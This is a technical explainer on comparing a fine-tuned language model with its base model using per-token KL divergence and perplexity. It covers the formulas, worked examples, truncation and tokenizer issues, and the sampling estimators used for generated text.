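# Measuring how far a fine-tuned language model departs from its base model with per-token KL divergence and perplexity

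## The two measures and how the comparison is run

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers usually train it first on a very large body of text, then adapt it to a subject, style or task through much shorter rounds of training called fine-tuning. Each round of fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities, and two statistics describe the change. Per-token KL divergence, named for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced the measure in 1951, compares the model's predictions before and after fine-tuning. Perplexity compares one model's predictions with an actual text. Both require only some text and access to the probabilities, without human graders or a set of exam questions.

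### Tokens, models and fine-tuning

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in current models often has more than 100,000 entries. The text before a given position is called the prefix. For each prefix, the model outputs a next-token distribution, which is a set of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary, that add up to 1. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Likely next words include "blue", "green" and "clear", while "refrigerator" is very unlikely. To generate text, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the prefix and repeats.

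A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, begin their account of fine-tuning with its limits. Two kinds of fine-tuning matter here. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given answers. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) defines the objective as raising the log-probability of each token in the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Mueller and Gao (2026), in *Post-training*, describe this as learning from experience rather than copying training data. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse a very simple reward that is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so it does not depend directly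 on the wording of the reasoning before the answer.

"Base model" here means the model before the fine-tuning under study. Much of the literature reserves the term for models that have only been pretrained, but the comparison works just as well from a later starting point. For example, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses RL to make Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already follows instructions, state fewer falsehoods. In that study, Gemma-3-12B-IT is the base model and the model after RL is the fine-tuned model.

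### Surprisal, cross-entropy and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

surprisal = −ln p(token | prefix)

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, one with probability 1/2 has 0.69 nats, and one with probability 1/100 has 4.6 nats. Surprisal is in nats when computed with the natural logarithm and in bits when computed with the base-2 logarithm. One nat equals about 1.44 bits.

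Averaging the surprisal over all N tokens of a text gives the cross-entropy, and raising e to that power gives the perplexity:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token at position t | prefix at t)

perplexity = exp(cross-entropy)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three words, red, blue and green, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text, because most of the words are red. Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model, so the second model would do worse than the first on a text that was mostly blue.

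The text used to measure perplexity must not come from the training data, or the perplexity will be artificially low. This matters in fine-tuning because the most convenient examples are often the ones the model has just trained on. The two models must also share a vocabulary. A tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces produces more tokens, many of them easy to guess, which lowers the average loss per token even if the model predicts the text no better.

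### KL divergence at one position

Perplexity takes account only of the token that actually came next. KL divergence takes in the whole distribution. Write p(v) for the base model's probability of token v after some prefix, and q(v) for the fine-tuned model's probability of the same token after the same prefix. Then

forward KL = KL(base || fine-tuned) = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

reverse KL = KL(fine-tuned || base) = Σ q(v) ln( q(v) / p(v) )

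where each sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Both are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and neither has an upper limit. The forward KL is the extra surprisal to expect, on average, if the base model picks the next token and the fine-tuned model has to predict it. It becomes large where fine-tuning has nearly ruled out a token that the base model thought likely. The reverse KL becomes large in the opposite case, where the fine-tuned model favours a token that the base model had nearly ruled out.

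Studies report KL divergence in different directions and units, so a figure is nearly useless for comparison unless both are stated. *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026) uses the forward KL to track how a model specialised for search loses its ability to handle ordinary language, while *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) uses the reverse KL to monitor a model through successive rounds of training. Both call the result drift from the original model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their mean. It is symmetric, so there is no direction to choose, and it cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports bits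 per byte of text, which puts models with different tokenizers on one scale.

KL divergence is measured token by token because comparing two models' distributions over complete answers would require a sum over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^50 answers of ten tokens alone. Sullivan and Koller call that computation intractable, and in their experiments they instead measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. At a single position, the sum has only one term per vocabulary entry, so a computer can calculate it exactly. The per-token values are then averaged over enough positions to keep the sampling error small.

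### Running the comparison

llama.cpp's *Perplexity* documentation describes a working version of the whole procedure. llama.cpp is an open-source program for running language models, and its developers built the perplexity tool to measure the damage from quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. The same calculation works for any two models that share a vocabulary.

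The first step is to choose a text. Contributors to llama.cpp conventionally use the test portion of Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The tokenizer turns the text into one sequence of tokens, which both models receive. At each position, each model predicts the next token from the tokens that precede it in the text, regardless of what the model predicted earlier. If the models generated their own text instead, the preceding tokens would soon differ, and a gap between the predicted distributions could come from that difference as well as from the fine-tuning.

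Some set-ups need only one copy of the model in memory. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* freezes the original weights and trains a small LoRA adapter. With the adapter switched off, the model returns the base distribution.

Next, the software records a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. On Wikitext-2, the resulting file takes up 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3, whose vocabulary is about four times as large. llama.cpp keeps the file from being even larger by rounding the values to 16-bit integers, which leaves a small noise floor. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with its own rounded record, has a mean KL of 0.00055 nats, where exact arithmetic would give zero. An 8-bit version of the model has a mean KL of 0.0014 nats and a common 4-bit version 0.031, so the rounding matters only when measuring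 very small changes.

The software computes the KL over the vocabulary at each position from the two sets of log-probabilities. Many studies take a shortcut that changes the quantity being measured. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) uses only the first token of the answer and keeps only the fine-tuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens, rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The result therefore misses any change among tokens outside those ten. Sometimes, though, a restriction is unavoidable. *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* studies a model that gained new tokens during fine-tuning. The base model has no probabilities for these tokens, so the comparison uses only the old vocabulary and rescales the probabilities.

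Another method, common during RL training, takes less compute because it skips the sum over the vocabulary. Lambert gives a few lines of code for it in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. The model in training generates text, and each generated token's log-probability under the base model is subtracted from its log-probability under the model in training. The average difference approaches the reverse KL over many samples, but the difference on a single sample can be far off, and even negative.

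Perplexity takes almost no extra computation. Each model's log-probability for the token that actually came next is already stored, and averaging the negative of these values over the text gives that model's cross-entropy. When the text consists of prompts and answers, researchers usually score only the answers, and the KL average should then cover the same positions.

The last step is to check how the KL varies across positions. Besides the mean, llama.cpp prints percentiles and the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. In one test, its developers compared two copies of Llama 3 8B that differed only in their 16-bit number format. The mean KL was 0.000025 nats and the median about half that, but the largest value at any one position was 0.012, nearly 500 times the mean. Fine-tuning changes a model far more than a different number format does, but there too a given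 mean can come from a slight shift everywhere or from a few positions where the models disagree sharply.

### Where the text comes from

The prefixes determine which part of a model's behaviour the comparison covers. Human-written text stays fixed, so measurements can be compared across models and stages of training. Its weakness is that chat models are seldom used to continue text such as an encyclopedia article. According to llama.cpp's documentation, fine-tuned models typically have a higher perplexity even though people rate their outputs more highly.

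Text generated by the base model covers the contexts that model tended to produce, so the comparison shows how fine-tuning has changed its predictions there. Text from the fine-tuned model covers the contexts that arise after fine-tuning. *Sparse but Critical* uses this second kind of text for models trained with RL. It follows the RL model's answers token by token and measures at each position how far the base model's predictions would have to shift to produce them. A study can also use both kinds of text. The forward KL then naturally pairs with the base model's answers and the reverse KL with the fine-tuned model's, because the weights in each formula come from the model that wrote the text.

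Perplexity is harder to interpret on generated text, because a model on average predicts its own samples better than another model does. A low perplexity for the fine-tuned model on its own answers is therefore not evidence of improvement. *TuneShift-KD* (2026), a method for passing on what a fine-tuned model has learned when the original training data are missing, uses this bias to find prompts on which the two models differ. Both models answer each prompt, and the fine-tuned model scores both answers. The method keeps the prompts where the fine-tuned model's own answer has a perplexity below 1.5 and the base model's answer does not.

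### One position by hand

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the prefix is "The court dismissed the". The base model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Fine-tuning on appeal judgments changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Token | Base | Fine-tuned | Term in forward KL | Term in reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| case | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.236 | −0.168 |
| appeal | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.139 | +0.277 |
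| claim | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum (nats) | | | 0.097 | 0.109 |

The first term of the forward KL, for example, is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.236. Individual terms can be negative, but the sum cannot.

If the next word in the text is "appeal", its surprisal falls from 1.61 nats under the base model to 0.92 under the fine-tuned one, so the prediction has improved. If the next word is "case", its surprisal rises from 0.36 to 0.69, so the prediction is worse. If it is "claim", the surprisal is the same under both models. The forward KL is 0.097 in all three cases because its formula does not use the word that actually follows.

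Real models show the same split on a larger scale. In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) trained several models to stop repeating two propaganda narratives, then checked for side effects on reference answers that the training should have left alone. One version of Qwen-14B had a mean KL from its base model of 0.184 and a perplexity of 1.44. A version of Lapa, a model adapted to Ukrainian, had a lower KL of 0.142 but a perplexity of 48.2. The reported cross-entropy changes imply that both models started with perplexities between 1.3 and 1.4, so the model with the smaller KL had become far worse at predicting the reference answers. Part of the contrast may come from the averaging, since the cross-entropy covers only answer tokens and Makovska and Fletcher describe no such limit for the KL. Even so, KL alone would have ranked Qwen as the more damaged model, because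 it measures the size of a change and not, as perplexity does, whether the change improved predictions on this text.

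## What the mathematics says about reading them together

Makovska and Fletcher's two models rank in opposite orders under KL and perplexity. A short equation relating the two measures shows how this can happen. It involves the distributions of the base model, the fine-tuned model, and whatever produced the text.

### How a change in perplexity relates to KL

Write h(v) for the probability that token v really follows a given prefix in the kind of text under test. For human writing nobody knows h, but the text is a sample from it. The surprisal to expect from a model m on such text splits into two parts:

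−Σ h(v) ln m(v) = entropy of h + KL(h || m)

The entropy is the surprisal that would remain even with perfect predictions. The KL term is the extra surprisal that comes from the model's errors. Subtracting the base model's expected surprisal from the fine-tuned model's removes the entropy, which is the same for both:

change in log-perplexity = KL(h || fine-tuned) − KL(h || base)

Log-perplexity is the cross-entropy, and "change" means fine-tuned minus base throughout. We can measure the left-hand side without knowing h because it is the average of ln(p/q) over the tokens in the text, where p and q are the base and fine-tuned models' probabilities for each token. *TensorSLM* (2025), a method for compressing small language models, writes the same change as a sum of such log ratios.

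Perplexity falls when fine-tuning brings the model closer to the source of the text and rises when it takes the model further away. The equation does not include the KL between the two models, so two models can predict a text equally well while making very different predictions.

For two kinds of text, however, the equation contains the KL between the models. If the base model wrote the text, h is the base distribution, the second term is zero, and the change in log-perplexity equals the forward KL. If the fine-tuned model wrote it, the first term is zero and the change equals minus the reverse KL. On average, perplexity must therefore rise on the base model's samples and fall on the fine-tuned model's samples, whether the fine-tuning helped or did damage.

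This helps in interpreting some published scores. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) proposes judging a compressed model by its perplexity on the original model's outputs. If those outputs are random samples, the log of that perplexity is the original model's entropy plus the forward KL. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) reports the base model's perplexity on a compressed model's answers, and each model's perplexity on its own answers. Dividing the base model's perplexity on the compressed model's answers by the compressed model's own perplexity on them, then taking the log, would estimate KL(compressed || base), but only if the compressed model sampled those answers from its unaltered probabilities. Greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token), a lowered temperature and other common sampling settings all produce text from a different distribution.

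For any other text, a little algebra gives

change in log-perplexity = forward KL − Σ (h(v) − p(v)) ln( q(v)/p(v) )

The last sum is large when fine-tuning raises the probability of tokens that the base model had underrated for this text and lowers the probability of those it had overrated. Any change to the model's predictions has a positive forward KL, and perplexity improves only if the sum exceeds this KL.

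### When gains and losses cancel

Suppose a text consists of two tokens, A and B, in equal shares and in no predictable order. The base model always gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. Fine-tuning reverses this to 0.2 and 0.8. Each model's cross-entropy is −½ ln 0.8 − ½ ln 0.2 = 0.916 nats, so both perplexities are exactly 2.5. The KL divergence between them is 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4 = 0.83 nats in either direction. Both models do worse than one that gives each token 0.5, which would have a perplexity of 2, because the base model overestimates A and the fine-tuned model overestimates B.

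The same pair of models gives quite different perplexities on texts with other proportions of A and B:

| Share of A in the text | Base perplexity | Fine-tuned perplexity | Change in log-perplexity | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (as the base model writes) | 1.65 | 3.79 | +0.83 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 20% (as the fine-tuned model writes) | 3.79 | 1.65 | −0.83 | 0.83 |

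Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, looked for this cancellation in real models. They plotted the change in each Wikitext-2 token's log-probability under four quantization schemes, and the changes looked like symmetric noise around zero. They argue that because perplexity depends only on the average log-probability, any amount of symmetric noise would leave it unchanged even as the generated text got worse, so they recommend reporting KL next to perplexity. The identity limits this argument. On text sampled from the base model, the expected average drop in log-probability is the forward KL, so the changes cannot average to zero unless the models agree. They can cancel fully only on text where the base model's own predictions were off.

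Percentages can also exaggerate how much more sensitive KL is. *ApexQuant* (2026) compares several ways of compressing models to about four bits per weight and finds that the results span 8% in perplexity but a factor of 3.5 in KL. An 8% difference in perplexity is 0.077 nats of log-perplexity. A rise in KL from 0.03 to 0.105 nats, for example, is a factor of 3.5 but a difference of only 0.075 nats. Equal absolute changes look far bigger in KL in percentage terms because KL starts from zero, while perplexity includes the entropy of the text.

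### Reading the two numbers together

The table applies when KL is computed over the full vocabulary and averaged over the same token positions used for perplexity, in a text that neither model generated.

| KL | Perplexity | What one may infer | What one may not infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Lower | The change was small on average and suited this text. | That the model kept its behaviour on other kinds of text. |
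| Low | Unchanged | The models predict nearly alike after most of these prefixes. | That they agree at every position, or after other prefixes. |
| Low | Higher | The text contains tokens that the base model thought unlikely and the fine-tuned model thinks less likely still. | That the damage is slight because the KL is. |
| High | Lower | The model moved a long way, and on balance towards this text. | That its answers are more accurate, or that it lost nothing elsewhere. |
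| High | Unchanged | Better predictions at some tokens offset worse ones at others. | That the fine-tuning had little effect. |
| High | Higher | The model moved away from this text. | That it got worse at its job, which may not involve text like this. |

KL can stay low while perplexity rises sharply if fine-tuning lowers the probability of even one token that is improbable under the base model but common in the text. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 1 in 10,000 and fine-tuning cuts it to 1 in 100 million. The forward KL is below 0.001 nats, because it weights the change in each token's log-probability by the token's base-model probability. If that token makes up 5% of the text, perplexity rises by 58%. This is most likely to happen on text unfamiliar to the base model, such as a new language or file format.

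There is no general threshold between "low" and "high" KL. The best evidence on scale comes from compressed models. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added noise to six models and found that all of them kept their original accuracy on standard tests while KL stayed below 0.01. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often the most likely token changes at a given KL in 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models. For small changes, the share of positions where the most likely token changed grew roughly with the square root of the KL. A small shift in a model's logits (raw scores) moves the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to the shift, while KL grows with the square of the shift.

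The conversion factor varied fourfold between models and texts, from 0.13 to 0.57, so a mean KL of 0.01 corresponds to a new top token at anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of positions. Felicio traces most of the variation between texts to averaging. Over 100 positions, a mean KL of 0.01 can come from a slight shift at every position or from a KL of 1 at a single position, which changes at most one top token. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, largely avoids this problem. The rate of changed top tokens was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Felicio also compared pairs of compressed models measured on different original models and texts. The compressed model with more changed top tokens had the lower KL in 11% of cases and the lower total variation in 1%.

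Fine-tuning may not follow the same conversion. Felicio found that standard compression methods disturb the top two tokens much as random noise does, whereas fine-tuning deliberately makes particular tokens more or less likely.

The same distinction between the size of a change and its direction applies to test scores. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) write a compressed model's score as the original's score plus the fraction of questions gained minus the fraction lost. They measured 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Among the 17 closest to the original, with a KL of at most 0.064, KL had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of changed outcomes and zero with the score itself.

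Perplexity did no better at ranking those 17 models. It measures whether predictions improved, but only on the text used to compute it, which here was Wikipedia, while the tests covered skills such as coding, mathematics and tool use. With so few models, the true correlations could be well above or below zero. Still, neither KL divergence nor perplexity, alone or together, can replace a test of the task when the models are this close.

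### From single tokens to whole texts

So far KL has compared predictions after one prefix at a time. The divergence between two models as writers of whole texts is a different quantity, defined by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, as a sum over every possible text. The two are related by the chain rule:

KL(first || second) over whole texts = Σ over positions t of the average of KL(first || second) at t, over prefixes written by the first model

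*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the proof in a few lines. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio of two models' probabilities for a text is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Averaging over texts sampled from the first model turns each term into the KL divergence at that position, with prefixes weighted by how likely the first model is to write them.

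The condition on the prefixes is easy to overlook. In a two-token example, both models start with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. They agree after A, but after B they disagree as in the cancelling example, with a KL of 0.83 nats. The whole-text KL is therefore 0.1 × 0.83 = 0.083 nats. On human texts, half of which start with B, the per-token values add up to 0.42 nats on average, five times as much, and on texts that all start with A they add up to zero. All three results are correct, but only the first is the divergence between the models; the other two describe how the models differ after the prefixes in the chosen texts.

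Mean per-token KL on Wikipedia articles measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's next-token predictions on that text, not how much the two models' own answers would differ.

The chain rule also explains why a whole-text forward KL must be computed on the base model's text and a whole-text reverse KL on the fine-tuned model's text. Per-token KL has no such restriction, as Zucchet and Linderman (2026) stress in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. They study distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's probabilities, and treat the choice of text and the choice of divergence as separate settings. A researcher measuring a fine-tuned model can likewise choose them separately, for example by computing the reverse KL on the base model's answers, but the total is then neither whole-text divergence.

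*VeriCache* (2026), which deals with errors from compressing a model's working memory, points out that whole-text KL grows at least in proportion to length if the per-token KL averages at least some fixed amount at every step. llama.cpp's developers measured a mean of about 0.03 nats per token for a common 4-bit version of Llama 3. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, that rate would add up to 30 nats, making the typical answer from the first model about 10 trillion times less probable under the second. However, any one long answer is very improbable under both models, and the second may simply phrase the same content differently. Anyone comparing published figures needs to know whether they are per token or per answer. For example, Amini and colleagues report a KL of 6.76 between a version of GPT-2 tuned to write positive film reviews and its predecessor. That figure covers whole texts and would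 be enormous per token.

Researchers have to estimate the whole-text KL from samples, but for long texts one sample may come close. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives an approximation in which the per-token KLs along a single long text add up to the whole-text KL, provided that the first model generated the text.

### Direction and probabilities near zero

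The forward KL suits the study of what a model has lost, because it weights each token by its probability under the base model. Felicio uses KL(original || compressed) for a similar reason, to study how compression disturbs the original model's decisions. The reverse KL suits the study of how unusual the new behaviour would have been before fine-tuning, and it is convenient in RL, where the model in training generates the text anyway.

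For small changes the choice hardly matters. Zucchet and Linderman note that forward and reverse KL behave alike when two distributions are close, and the three-token example with "case", "appeal" and "claim" gave 0.097 and 0.109. The two come apart when one model nearly rules out something the other considers possible. Suppose there are two tokens, the base model gives the first a probability of 0.1, and fine-tuning reduces it:

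| Fine-tuned probability | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Jensen–Shannon (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.144 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| 0.0001 | 0.596 | 0.105 | 0.036 |
| 0.00000001 | 1.517 | 0.105 | 0.036 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.105 | 0.036 |

The forward KL contains the term 0.1 × ln(0.1/q). As q shrinks, the logarithm grows without limit while the weight stays at 0.1. In the reverse KL, the weight is q itself, which shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the value levels off. The second and third rows barely differ in practice, since a user would see the token about once in 10,000 draws in one and practically never in the other. Yet the forward KL more than doubles between them, and a few such positions can dominate an average.

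A language model's output formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but rounding can. The common 16-bit format FP16 stores 0.00000001 as zero, which can turn a KL of 1.5 into infinity. Storing log-probabilities instead avoids this failure.

Rounding can also distort very small KL values. When two models are nearly identical, the positive and negative terms of the KL almost cancel, and the remainder may be mostly rounding error. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested the KL functions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For simple distributions with a true KL near 10⁻⁷, over 85% of the 32-bit results were wrong by at least 1%, and at still smaller values about 30% were negative. In 16-bit arithmetic, comparable errors appear at a KL of about 0.001, close to the value for llama.cpp's 8-bit Llama 3.

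The usual advice is to replace negative results with zero. Yang and colleagues object that this hides the symptom, since many of the wrong values are positive. Their repair for distributions over tokens starts from an equivalent formula:

KL(p || q) = Σ ( p(v) ln( p(v)/q(v) ) − p(v) + q(v) )

The two added terms sum to zero over the vocabulary and make each bracket zero or positive, so large terms of opposite sign no longer have to cancel. The code must still calculate each bracket carefully, ideally from the logits, because extra precision at the end cannot recover what was lost in rounding the log-probabilities.

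The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite even when one model gives a token zero probability, because the average of the two distributions is zero only where both are. *Sparse but Critical* gives this as one reason for using it on RL-trained models, along with its symmetry and its upper limit, which stops extreme values from dominating the totals. Because of that limit, however, it barely changes when a token goes from rare to impossible, and its values in the last three rows of the table are identical to three decimal places. It also has no direct link to perplexity, whereas a forward KL of 0.1 nats corresponds to a 0.1-nat rise in log-perplexity on the base model's samples.

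### Keeping only the most likely tokens

Full distributions are so large that many studies keep only the top k tokens. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Nikolić and colleagues put the size of a full distribution at about 485 kilobytes per position, compared with 480 bytes for the 60 most likely tokens. The measured KL divergence depends heavily on how researchers treat the remaining tokens.

Call the retained tokens the head and all others the tail, with the same division for both models. The full KL then splits exactly into three parts:

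full KL = KL between the head and tail totals + P(head) × KL within the head + P(tail) × KL within the tail

P(head) and P(tail) are the total probabilities the first model assigns to the two groups, and "within" means that the probabilities in a group have been rescaled to sum to 1.

The most common shortcut rescales the head in both models and reports only the KL within it. This misses any probability that moves between head and tail. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, construct a case with twelve tokens, four of them in the head. The tail's total probability is 0.2 in the first model and 0.6 in the second, but the proportions within the head are the same. The rescaled KL is zero, while the full KL is 0.335 nats. The shortcut can also overstate the full KL, because it drops the factor P(head). If the head holds only half the probability,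 the rescaled KL can be up to twice the full KL. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) accordingly treats the rescaled version as a different objective from full KL, rather than a way to compute it with less compute.

Researchers sometimes want this omission. The base model favours common filler words such as "the" as the first token of an answer, and *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* applies its ten-token limit so that these words do not distort the comparison. But if fine-tuning mainly taught the model to skip the filler and answer at once, the measure misses much of the training's effect.

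A safer method keeps the tail as one extra entry holding its total probability. This retains the first two parts of the formula and loses the third. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the result cannot exceed the full KL, and the missing amount is small when the tail has little probability. In Khanbayov and Kurban's example, this method would give the full 0.335 nats, because the proportions within the tail did not change either. Felicio kept the top 64 tokens plus a tail entry and found that the full-vocabulary KL was typically 0.3% larger. *Prune, Don't Merge* applies the same idea to the Jensen–Shannon divergence with 20 tokens and describes its values as lower bounds.

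The division above assumes the same head for both models. If each model keeps its own top k, a token in the first model's list can be missing from the second's, which makes the KL infinite. Nikolić and colleagues prevent this by giving missing tokens a log-probability of −10. Under that rule, a token with a rescaled probability of 0.1 in the original model contributes 0.77 nats when it drops out of the other model's list. That amount depends on the researchers' choice of floor, and is the same whether the token fell just below the cut-off or almost to zero.

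Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.95, so the number of tokens varies by position. Software often samples from such a set, so comparing the truncated distributions shows how the models differ in what they would write. Top-p truncation has the same problem with missing tokens, so *Sparse but Critical* pairs it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The study repeated its measurements with other cut-offs and with estimates of the full distributions, and its main pattern of little change at most positions remained.

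None of these truncated values satisfies the identity between KL and perplexity, because the identity requires the whole vocabulary. Calculating perplexity requires the probability of the token that actually came next, which is sometimes outside the top tokens. Software that stores only the top tokens should also save that probability.

### Models with different tokenizers

Per-token KL compares the probabilities two models assign to each vocabulary entry, so the models must share a tokenizer. If their tokenizers differ, one model may predict a whole word where the other predicts only its first syllable, and after a few words their token positions no longer line up.

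Perplexity per token still exists for both models, but the averages are over different units. Suppose a passage is 1,000 bytes long. One model splits it into 250 tokens with an average surprisal of 2 nats, which is a perplexity of 7.4. The other splits it into 200 tokens averaging 2.5 nats, which is a perplexity of 12.2. Both gave the passage a total surprisal of 500 nats, so they predicted it equally well. Dividing the total by something that does not depend on the tokenizer removes the discrepancy:

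bits per byte = total surprisal in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models score 0.72 bits per byte. The usual calculation slightly understates the probability a model gives to the text, because most tokenizers could encode the same passage in several ways and the calculation counts only the standard encoding.

KL can be put on the same scale, bits per byte, by computing it over whole texts. The first model generates many texts, both models score them, and the average difference in total log-probability estimates the whole-text KL. Converting that estimate to bits and dividing by the average number of bytes per text gives bits per byte. The estimate depends on sampling because KL can no longer be calculated exactly over the vocabulary at each position.

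Fine-tuning usually leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so per-token KL can be computed directly between a base model and its fine-tuned version. But the results for two such pairs, for example a fine-tuned Llama and a fine-tuned Qwen, each with its own base model, aren't directly comparable if the pairs use different tokenizers, because the average token covers more text in one pair than in the other. Multiplying each pair's mean KL by its number of tokens and dividing by the number of bytes puts the pairs on one scale, as long as the text is the same.

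## How many samples a reliable estimate needs

Every KL or perplexity figure is an average over a limited amount of text, so another text of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure. Using more text makes the figure more reliable, but the amount needed varies widely. When a model generates the text, researchers can choose between several formulas for estimating the same KL, and some need hundreds of times as many samples as others. When the text is fixed, the number of documents often matters more than the number of tokens.

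### Three estimators for generated text

To estimate the reverse KL, KL(fine-tuned || base), we sample answers from the fine-tuned model and score them with both models. As before, q is the fine-tuned model's probability for a token and p is the base model's.

The simplest estimator, plain Monte Carlo, averages ln(q/p) over the generated tokens, a shortcut common in RL training. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, calls it k1. It is unbiased, so the estimates would average out to the true KL if we repeated the sampling many times. With few samples, however, an estimate can be negative.

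Schulman's k3 estimator adds a correction. Write r for p/q, the base model's probability divided by the fine-tuned model's. Then

k1 = −ln r

k3 = −ln r + (r − 1)

For tokens sampled from the fine-tuned model, r averages 1, because Σ q(v) × p(v)/q(v) is the sum of the base model's probabilities. The added term, r − 1, therefore averages zero and leaves the estimator unbiased. It also prevents negative values, since ln r is never larger than r − 1, and it usually reduces the noise, because it has the opposite sign to k1.

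The third estimator, from Amini and colleagues, uses a standard variance-reduction technique called Rao–Blackwellization. They use the generated text only to supply prefixes. At each position, they compute the exact KL over the whole vocabulary, regardless of which token the model picked next, and add up the results over the answer. The sum can't be negative because none of its terms can. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than plain Monte Carlo's. Some noise remains because the prefixes are still sampled at random.

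The earlier example with "The court dismissed the" shows how the three differ at a single position, where the true reverse KL is 0.109 nats:

| Sampled token | Probability of sampling it | k1 | k3 | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| case | 0.5 | −0.336 | 0.064 | 0.109 |
| appeal | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.109 |
| claim | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.109 |
| Mean | | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.487 | 0.071 | 0 |

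The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples. Reducing it to a tenth of the true KL here takes about 2,000 samples with k1 and about 43 with k3.

Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the true value would therefore take 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. With a true KL of 0.5, it would take 400 with k1 and about 290 with k3. Schulman also tested k2, which is half the square of ln r. Its standard deviation was close to that of k3, but its bias grew from 0.2% of the true value at the smaller KL to 25% at the larger.

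### The film-review experiment

On this evidence, k3 looks like the better choice throughout, and many RL libraries use it. Amini and colleagues found a case where it does far worse than k1. They started from a version of GPT-2 that already wrote film reviews and trained it to prefer positive ones. For the comparison, they took the first two to eight tokens of 512 real reviews as prompts and had the fine-tuned model complete each one 4,000 times. They then calculated how much each estimator would vary with only 1, 5 or 10 completions per prompt. The KL here covers whole completions:

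| Estimator | 1 completion per prompt | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo (k1) | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations of the average over all 512 prompts, so even the first column uses 512 completions. An estimate from a single completion is much noisier, with a typical spread of about 3.6 nats (0.16 × √512), more than half the KL itself.

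The problem with k3 comes from the ratio r. Fine-tuning made negative reviews very unlikely, but the earlier model produced them readily. When the fine-tuned model produces one, r is enormous, and that one completion can outweigh all the others. The effect was strongest for prompts that opened neutrally or negatively.

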